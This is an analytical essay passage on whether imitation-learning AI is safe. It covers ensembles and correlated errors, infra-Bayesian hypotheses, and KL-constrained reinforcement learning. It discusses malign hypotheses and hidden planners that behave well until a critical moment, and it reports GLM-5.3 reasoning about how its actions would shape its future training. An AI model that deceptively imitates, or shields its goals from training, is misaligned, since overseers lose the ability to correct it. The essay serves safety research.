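Suppose each newly trained network is an independent draw from the posterior. If the correct hypothesis has a small posterior weight s, designers need about 4.6/s networks for a 99 percent chance that at least one is correct. That is about 4,700 networks if malign hypotheses outweigh the correct one by a factor of $2^{10}$, and about $6 \times 10^{30}$ if the factor is $2^{100}$.

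The draws are unlikely to be independent. One commenter on the 2021 post worried that networks trained the same way would share odd errors, and Hubinger pointed to evidence that such networks vary little, and less as they grow. Cohen accepted this and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Later measurements support the worry, even for models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on 99.87 percent of such questions. More accurate models agreed more, so better networks may make a worse committee. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of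 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These correlations hurt a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. But Cohen's imitator asks whenever even one model disagrees, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A program that asked about every disagreement would therefore have been wrong without asking on at most 1.6 percent of the questions, though it would have asked about at least about 8 percent. At one decision an hour, a 1.6 percent error rate would mean up to about 140 unnoticed errors a year, even though it would be excellent on an exam.

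Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and measured how often two of them accepted the same false one. If each accepts a share p of the false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With p at 20 percent and ρ at 0.36, the probability that both models accept a false claim is 9.8 percent. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2 percent, and even independent errors would leave it at 4 percent. In the experiment, when a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, joint acceptance rose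 slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the answers, because two models that both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must each be wrong about one of them. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right, and the error goes undetected. Malign networks that all predicted an open gate in hour 1,000 would be equally consistent.

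All of these studies count ordinary errors, mostly on exam-like questions, so they don't measure how often independently trained networks would turn malign at the same time. But they make it hard to assume that an ensemble will contain a dissenter when one is needed. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, which Cohen wrote with Bengio, Hutter and Russell, calls ensembles a possible step in the right direction. However, it expresses reluctance to endorse them where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important cluster of plausible hypotheses.

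### When no hypothesis is exactly right

A network of fixed size can't match a person exactly, so realizability fails however varied the ensemble is. The proof for Cohen's imitator requires that the inverse of the correct hypothesis's posterior weight never rise on average, but for a hypothesis that is only nearly correct, this inverse can rise on average at every step.

Suppose the operator opens the gate in a random 1 percent of hours. The best honest hypothesis says 2 percent. A malign hypothesis says 1.2 percent until the critical hour, perhaps because the agents inside it have studied her more carefully. Both are wrong, but the malign one is closer, and over a year its weight relative to the honest one typically grows by a factor of about 150 billion. It gains this weight by predicting more accurately before the critical hour, whereas Switch gained nothing on Shut in 999 hours because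 Shut was exactly right. If the two start with equal weight and α is $10^{-14}$, as in the travel agency experiment, the honest hypothesis drops out of the top set after about 15 months, and the imitator can then act in the critical hour without asking.

A wide class may well contain better honest hypotheses, but without realizability the theorem doesn't promise one that stays in the top set.

Kosoy's replacement is infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can describe the parts of the world that the learner has the computing power to model and leave the rest unspecified. The learner prepares for the worst distribution in the set. A true hypothesis about the operator might be only that she opens the gate with a probability between 0.5 and 3 percent.

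If an imitator took the lowest probability that this set allows for each action, it would open the gate by itself in 0.5 percent of hours, leave it shut in 97 percent, and ask in the other 2.5 percent. It would ask about 220 questions a year for as long as this hypothesis stayed in the top set. If the hypothesis stayed there forever, the sum of cubed query probabilities would be infinite, so Cohen's bound couldn't carry over unchanged. But a partial description can be much shorter than a complete one, so the prior weight in a new bound might be much larger than w.

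In 2021, Kosoy said she had some idea how to use this approach to imitate systems too complex to simulate. She thought it also resolved several philosophical problems about priors, with details still to work out. She couldn't yet specify the right prior over such hypotheses, and thought that specifying it would be most of the work of building a generally intelligent AI. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether the approach would work. Neither gave a bound on the number of questions for this approach.

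### An argument for imitation without a bound

There may be good reasons to trust an imitator that no theorem covers. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be an obviously terrible imitation of a person. Since training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, they want a careful defence of every step in any argument that it would cause extinction. They examine six such arguments and reject them all.

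Hubinger describes how a planner inside the network could imitate well during training in order to pursue its own goal later. Such a planner would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its outputs affect how training changes its parameters. Cohen and Hutter see no reason for these beliefs to develop. Training selects the planner only for its help with the current prediction, so it can do its job while assuming that nothing exists after the computation ends.

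They also doubt that the planner could survive training. The network must contain a part that predicts what the human would do, and the planner's only useful contribution during training is to approve that prediction, which takes no intelligence. Gradient descent should therefore replace the planner with a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves the predictions.

If this is right, gradient descent has an advantage over Bayes' rule, which can't distinguish Shut from Switch while their predictions agree. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produce the predictions, so it could gradually remove the mechanism for switching before it is ever used. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the planner and the imitating part share parameters.

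Another of the six arguments is that a network able to imitate human planning contains a planner, which might decide to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan as part of a prediction is different from carrying it out. Imitating a novelist who writes about a superintelligence also wouldn't produce a workable plan for taking over the world, because the novelist doesn't have one.

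Kosoy warned that a malign hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of running it, which Cohen's rule for asking doesn't prevent. Cohen and Hutter think this unlikely in a trained imitator, because a planner that has never affected anything outside its computation has no reason to think it can.

The argument is strongest for extinction, because causing it would be far out of character for nearly anyone. It gives less assurance in the dam example, since people do sometimes flood valleys by mistake. It also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well, but a network can imitate very well by any average measure and still depart from the operator in one hour out of a million.

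### What pure imitation costs

In 2025, the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth based a plan on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. In the plan, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, following rules that are supposed to make bad advice harmless on average. Developers record what the two do together and train an imitator on the records. The imitator then replaces the person and gets a smarter adviser, and the process repeats.

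A critic objected that an imitator captures what a person knows at one moment, but not how the person learns over weeks and months. He compared this to training a network on records of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, as it improved from beginner to grandmaster at chess. He was sure the network couldn't continue the improvement to a far superhuman level without further training. Developers could add a separate system for continual learning, but the result would not be a pure imitator, so the argument for its safety would no longer apply. Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn in the same way.

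Wyeth was more cautious in a later essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He suspects that imitation with massive neural networks isn't safe by default, and concedes that pure imitation would reduce performance by more than a constant factor compared with the usual methods. He still thinks some safe method should exist. He suggests training a new network from scratch and giving it recordings of the person's brain activity, at first nearly up to date and later more and more delayed. This might considerably raise w in the earlier bounds, because a shorter rule can predict a choice when the input includes the brain activity behind it. The main obstacle he sees is arranging the training so that the network has to predict only the person, not the rest of the world.

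### Optimizing against an imitator

Because of this drawback, developers usually treat imitation as a first stage. They train a language model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, while limiting its KL divergence from the original imitator. The limit should keep the model from doing things that a person would hardly ever do.

The main theorem in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows how little this guarantees when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture over all programs. Suppose a simple event has never happened, such as the water reaching the highest mark on the gauge. Every hypothesis about the operator has a twin, a Switch that matches it until that event and then follows a plan for earning nearly the maximum reward. If the twin takes Δ more bits to describe, it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight, and no data can change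 that ratio before the event happens. Once the water reaches the mark, the agent can therefore adopt the plan with a total divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 100, a lifetime limit above 100 bits doesn't stop it, even if the operator would never have acted that way.

More demonstrations hardly help. Simple events that occur during the demonstrations are no longer unprecedented, so the agent may have to wait for a slightly more complicated event. But as the number of demonstrations increases, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

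Cohen and his co-authors tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It could diverge from Mixtral by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and once both had fallen silent, staying silent added very little. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over this agent 89 percent of the time.

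A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. The 10-nat agents also moved a long way towards silence, and Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. So the agents stayed close to the imitator but moved far from the people the imitator was imitating. The experiment shows that an agent with a small budget can push a good imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't a Bayesian mixture and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

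They propose measuring the divergence from Cohen's cautious imitator instead. As long as the correct hypothesis is in the top set, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so an agent's divergence from the demonstrator is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. But α must again be well below w, and nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a network of useful size.

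### A model that reasons about its own training

Some recent evidence comes from GLM-5.3, a language model that had been through reinforcement learning. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe what they found while reading transcripts from routine tests for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

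A model would need this kind of reasoning to shield its goals from training. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about the training setup.

The finding weakens one part of Cohen and Hutter's case by showing that beliefs about parameter updates can arise in a trained network. It doesn't refute their case, because GLM-5.3 isn't a pure imitator, and they consider reinforcement learning agents much more dangerous than imitators.

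GLM-5.3 is one network from one training run, so it provides almost no evidence about m/w. Even if every training run were an independent draw from the posterior, 100 harmless networks would show only that the malign share of the posterior was probably below 3 percent. Researchers would also have to know that the networks were harmless, which tests could not establish, because a malign network would pass every test until the moment it was set to cause harm.
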